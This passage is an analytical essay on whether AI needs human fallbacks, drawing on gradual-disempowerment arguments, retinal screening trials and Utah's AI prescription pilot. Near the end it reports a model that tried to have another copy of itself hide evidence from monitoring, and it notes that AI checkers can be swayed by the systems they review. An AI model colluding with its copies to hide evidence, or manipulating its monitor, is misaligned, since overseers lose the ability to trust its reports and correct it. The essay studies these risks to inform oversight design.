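| Answering for outcomes | Remains, because the victims of rare failures still need somebody to sue |
| Checking owners | May grow, because a system that always obeys also carries out bad orders |
| Keeping institutions responsive to people | May grow, because institutions need people less |

If a minister told a benefits agency to stop payments in districts that voted for the opposition, human clerks might refuse, delay or call a journalist. An agent that reliably follows instructions would stop the payments. Its developer could train it to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training would then decide which orders it refuses. Human staff are often a weak check too, since many share their employer's outlook. But making the software more accurate does not remove the need for whatever check they provide.

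Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this point to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers, so businesses mostly sell to people who earn their money from work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate their people and extend their rights.

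If AI did the work, much of this pressure would disappear even if no AI system rebelled. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and people would stop learning skills that they expected machines to take over. Governments might try to protect human jobs, but the firms profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence those governments. A government that raises 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose most of its income if its workers went on strike or emigrated, but it would lose very little if that 80 percent came from the profits of a few AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence permanently, and that this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

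Proponents of this scenario have to argue mostly from incentives, since no society has yet run without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Oil states provide a partial test. Several autocracies live on oil money and tax their citizens lightly, as the theory predicts, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of state revenue, although Norway still needs its workers.

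Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument is a poor reason to keep a human fallback for each machine. A user who approves nearly all of an agent's requests gives the public no leverage over the company that runs it. People have leverage when an institution needs their work, and an employer who keeps a fallback only because the law requires it does not need that person's work.

### Whether AI can become reliable enough

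Under the break-even test, the reliability a system needs depends on the loss from each failure, so a system that drafts birthday invitations can qualify long before one that manages a power grid. Today's agents still fail too often to do most difficult work unsupervised, but they have improved so fast that their current failure rates are weak evidence of how reliable they will become.

A better objection is that nobody could prove that general AI is safe without a human fallback. Engineers can analyse a metro's limited list of hazards, but a general-purpose system has no such list, and testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time. Hospitals let doctors start work without such proof, after exams and a period of supervised practice, and it seems fair to hold AI to the same standard. But doctors' mistakes are largely independent, whereas a flaw in one model can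 affect every copy on the same day. A fleet of copies therefore needs stronger evidence than one doctor does, even if its average error rate is the same.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might outgrow human control. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect AI's effects to take decades to spread because organisations and laws change slowly. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, such as specifying what it should do and monitoring the results. They argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth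 using.

The telephone supports their point that adoption is slow, since Bell's last switchboard closed 89 years after Strowger's invention. But it did close, so slow adoption only delays the end of a job. If companies keep people in control because AI makes mistakes, they will also have less commercial reason to do so when it makes fewer.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with older technologies. The blogger concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects to their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. The blogger also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Elevator operators' jobs survived for decades after the first self-service cars and then disappeared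 quickly, which shows that gradual early effects do not rule out rapid change later, though it is not evidence that AI will follow the same course.

### The objection from where the work went

When automation eliminated earlier jobs, some of their functions moved up to people overseeing the machines. Mechanics maintained the telephone switches, control-room staff watched the metro trains, and regulators wrote the rules that halt trading in a falling market. People did this work because the switches and trains could not. General-purpose AI might do all of it, since it can monitor another system, repair its code and draft its rules. There is therefore no guarantee that people will keep a role overseeing it.

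Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about work in general, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic while a person still had to know which sums would answer the question, but AI systems can increasingly do both.

Supervision may even be one of the first functions that AI takes over from people. Anthropic now has another model approve commands in place of the user, and OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs. People have kept more of the work of choosing goals. Users still reject many of the plans that coding agents propose, and OpenAI's researchers credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind its models. That could change too, but an AI that set its own goals would raise a different problem, since a goal can be wrong simply because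 nobody wants it.

One reply is that people can remain accountable for AI without being ready to take over from it. An elevator's owner does not watch it all day, and a judge can rule on an elevator accident without knowing how to operate an elevator. Similarly, owners could pay for the harm that AI does, courts could decide claims and regulators could withdraw permission to use it, even if AI did all the engineering and supervision beneath them.

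This arrangement has several requirements.

- Victims can find out that they were harmed, and by what.
- The owner has enough money or insurance to pay.
- Somebody can switch the system off without stopping a service that people cannot do without. AT&T could not have done this in 1990.
- Courts and regulators have evidence that does not come only from the system under investigation.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a regulator with thousands of AI systems to inspect will be tempted to use AI for the inspections. A judge may likewise need an AI to explain how another AI failed. Courts, regulators and owners could still keep the final decision, but they would need to spend some time and money to understand what they were deciding. A company with faster rivals has little reason to spend that time and money unless the law requires everybody to.

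### Retiring one narrow task at a time

Regulators can authorise an AI system for one task, test it, and reduce human involvement in that task if the results are good, without deciding whether AI in general needs human supervision. American regulators have tried this with eye screening and prescription renewals.

#### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment can prevent most of the resulting blindness if doctors find the damage early. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office for this damage. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the images first.

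*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after four hours of training. For comparison, professional photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded them. The targets, set in advance, were 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

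| | System referred the patient | System cleared the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease, or only mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87 percent and specificity 90 percent among the 819 patients with complete results. The system missed one diseased patient in eight, and 4 percent of the people it cleared had the disease. Misses are less alarming here than they would be for a brake, because the disease usually progresses slowly and the test is repeated every year. If each year's miss were independent, the system would miss a diseased patient twice in a row in about one case in 63. Repeated misses are probably more common than that, because disease that is hard to see one year may still be hard to see the next.

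The task also meets most of the conditions for retiring a post. It involves answering one question, and an unclear photograph leads to a referral. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. Eye specialists still treat the patients, so the only human function retired is reading the photographs.

A later trial showed that the system reaches people who would otherwise go without a test. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people to either an AI test at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed screening, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. The trial measured attendance, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in everyday use.

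Adoption of AI eye screening has been slow. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found only about 15,000 claims for it in a large database that ran to mid-2023, though more than 38 million Americans have diabetes. Payment may be part of the reason. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has proposed a separate payment category for clinical software from 2027 that would include retinal AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

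#### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting a chatbot do work that the law reserves for licensed prescribers. A state programme can suspend some regulations while a company tests an AI product. Under this programme, Doctronic's chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

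A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

Human review shrinks in steps. The table's Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Its figures for Nolla Health, which began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

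| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Of every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Of a sample, every month | 5 to 10 percent | At least 10 percent |

A company also has to show good results before it moves to the next step. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic prescription renewals soon, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By October, about nine months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

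Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. A second doctor often thought the extra information was unnecessary, so at least one of the two supported 97 percent of these renewals. In about two of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing and neither doctor would approve the request as it stood. Doctors also considered 31 percent of the referrals to them overly cautious.

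As of spring 2026, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the trial. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk from disagreements between its system and the doctors, and rated it minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, and the state did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited. The doctors who reviewed the cases worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result, though the state has since begun an independent review.

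##### What 250 patients can show

Even with a perfect record over 250 patients, the rate of dangerous mistakes could be as high as 1.2 percent, by the 3/n bound. After 1,250 patients the limit would be 0.24 percent, or about one in 400. The evidence for any single drug is much thinner, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages 1.3 patients per drug. Doctors will probably see many renewals of common blood pressure pills and none of some other drugs.

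The drugs on Doctronic's list differ greatly in risk. They include vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. Nolla's trial has fewer patients but covers only eight products, all used on the skin. It therefore provides more evidence per drug, but about much less dangerous drugs. The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, HealthDay reports. A stricter plan could set a separate number of reviewed cases for each group of drugs.

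Whether a system passes also depends on the pass mark. Nolla must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time and identify every patient who should not get the drug, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's review plan lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Its 91 percent agreement would fall short of Nolla's minimum, but the 97 percent figure that includes the second doctor would meet it.

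Sampling is weaker still. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes five dangerous mistakes. A 10 percent sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 5 percent sample has a 23 percent chance. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault within a few months, but it will not protect most of the patients affected in the meantime. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might correct its excessive caution, but the earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence of how the adjusted system performs.

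##### Who answers for a renewal

The trial tests whether a company can be held responsible for an AI's decisions when no person checks each one. Doctronic remains responsible for the system, injured patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time. The licensing authority will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. That is better than making the doctor take the blame for the AI's mistakes, but it is untested whether a court would hold the company fully responsible.

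Patients and pharmacists can still ask for a doctor to look at a case. Keeping the professions' support has been harder. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial in April, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason will no longer apply once the first stage ends. For Nolla's trial, the state consulted the board beforehand, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

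Doctronic's chatbot holds open-ended conversations, so Utah's method suits general-purpose AI better than the retinal example does. In effect, the state has restricted a flexible system to a defined operating domain. Regulators could do the same for many common tasks, one at a time. But a task that comes up only a few times a year would never produce 250 cases to review, and after every major update regulators would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied. The method can remove the need for many human posts without showing that a general-purpose system is safe to leave unsupervised on any task it is given.

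### Whether a person helps when the AI is better

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that requiring oversight can make faulty software look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the employee using it. He proposed that agencies present evidence that the software suits the task and that the planned oversight works, then seek public approval. Utah follows part of this advice by collecting evidence before it reduces review, but the Doctronic plan does not include planting dangerous renewals to test whether the doctors notice them.

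*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In general, adding a person helped when people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

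A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer catches 30 percent of its 50 mistakes, which corrects 15 cases. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 2 percent of the right answers, that adds 19 new mistakes, so the total rises from 50 to 54. More generally, if the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes and overrules a share h of its right answers, the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only while

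c × (1 − a) > h × a

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time (a = 0.95) and the reviewer corrects 30 percent of its errors (c = 0.3), the reviewer improves accuracy only if they wrongly change less than about 1.6 percent of its correct answers (h). If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, that limit falls to 0.3 percent. A reviewer whose own performance stays the same can therefore begin to lower accuracy as the AI improves.

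The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which favours removing the person. If a doctor wrongly holds up a renewal, the patient usually has to make a phone call, but a missed drug interaction could be fatal. Reviewers who can only ask for more information, as Doctronic's mostly did, may therefore be worth having even if they are often wrong. The experiments also provide little evidence about emergencies, because most of them measured average performance on routine cases.

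Newer results suggest that the design of the person's job matters a great deal. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI rated the risk of each scan. One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, whereas normally two read every scan. Screening with the AI detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced reading work by 44 percent. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added. But it used them where they were most likely to be useful. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to click through one harmless request after another and added very little to its automatic check.

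### A second AI as the fallback

If a person adds so little, an owner could have a second AI check the first. Anthropic's check works this way, and Doctronic's plan also has a language model review every patient conversation. A second AI is cheap enough to examine every case rather than a sample of 5 or 10 percent.

The main danger is common-cause failure, in which checkers miss the same mistakes for the same reason. Suppose that an AI makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 cases and a checker misses 10 percent of them, so one case in 10,000 gets through. If the owner adds an equally good checker that misses mistakes independently of the first, only one case in 100,000 gets through. But if the new checker misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, because both learned from similar data, about one in 17,000 gets through. The second checker then reduces the harm by only 40 percent,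 not the 90 percent expected if the two were independent.

Real models do share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using another company's model as the checker therefore helps less than having other carriers helped AT&T's customers in 1990, when MCI's and Sprint's networks kept running during AT&T's outage.

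An AI checker can also fail in a way that a spare telephone switch cannot, because the system under review may influence it. OpenAI's monitoring caught one model trying to have another copy of itself hide evidence. Even when the system has no such intent, the checker may accept a persuasive but wrong explanation from it.

A backup that works differently from the AI shares fewer of its weaknesses. Ordinary code can block every request for a controlled drug, whatever anyone argues in the conversation, and Utah has such hard stops. A database lookup can show that a doctor has changed the dose, and a pharmacist may notice that a patient looks ill. But simple rules catch only the dangers somebody thought of, so they cannot replace a fallback for dangers nobody foresaw.

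A person is more useful here in studying a sample of cases than in approving each one, the role most approval buttons give them. Someone who reviews each case and catches 5 percent of what the checkers miss, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce the remaining harm by only 5 percent. But a reviewer who studies a sample and finds a kind of mistake that both AIs overlook can have it corrected in every copy. The reviewer could also plant errors to measure what the checkers miss. This work takes time, independence and skill, but it can be done without making the system wait.
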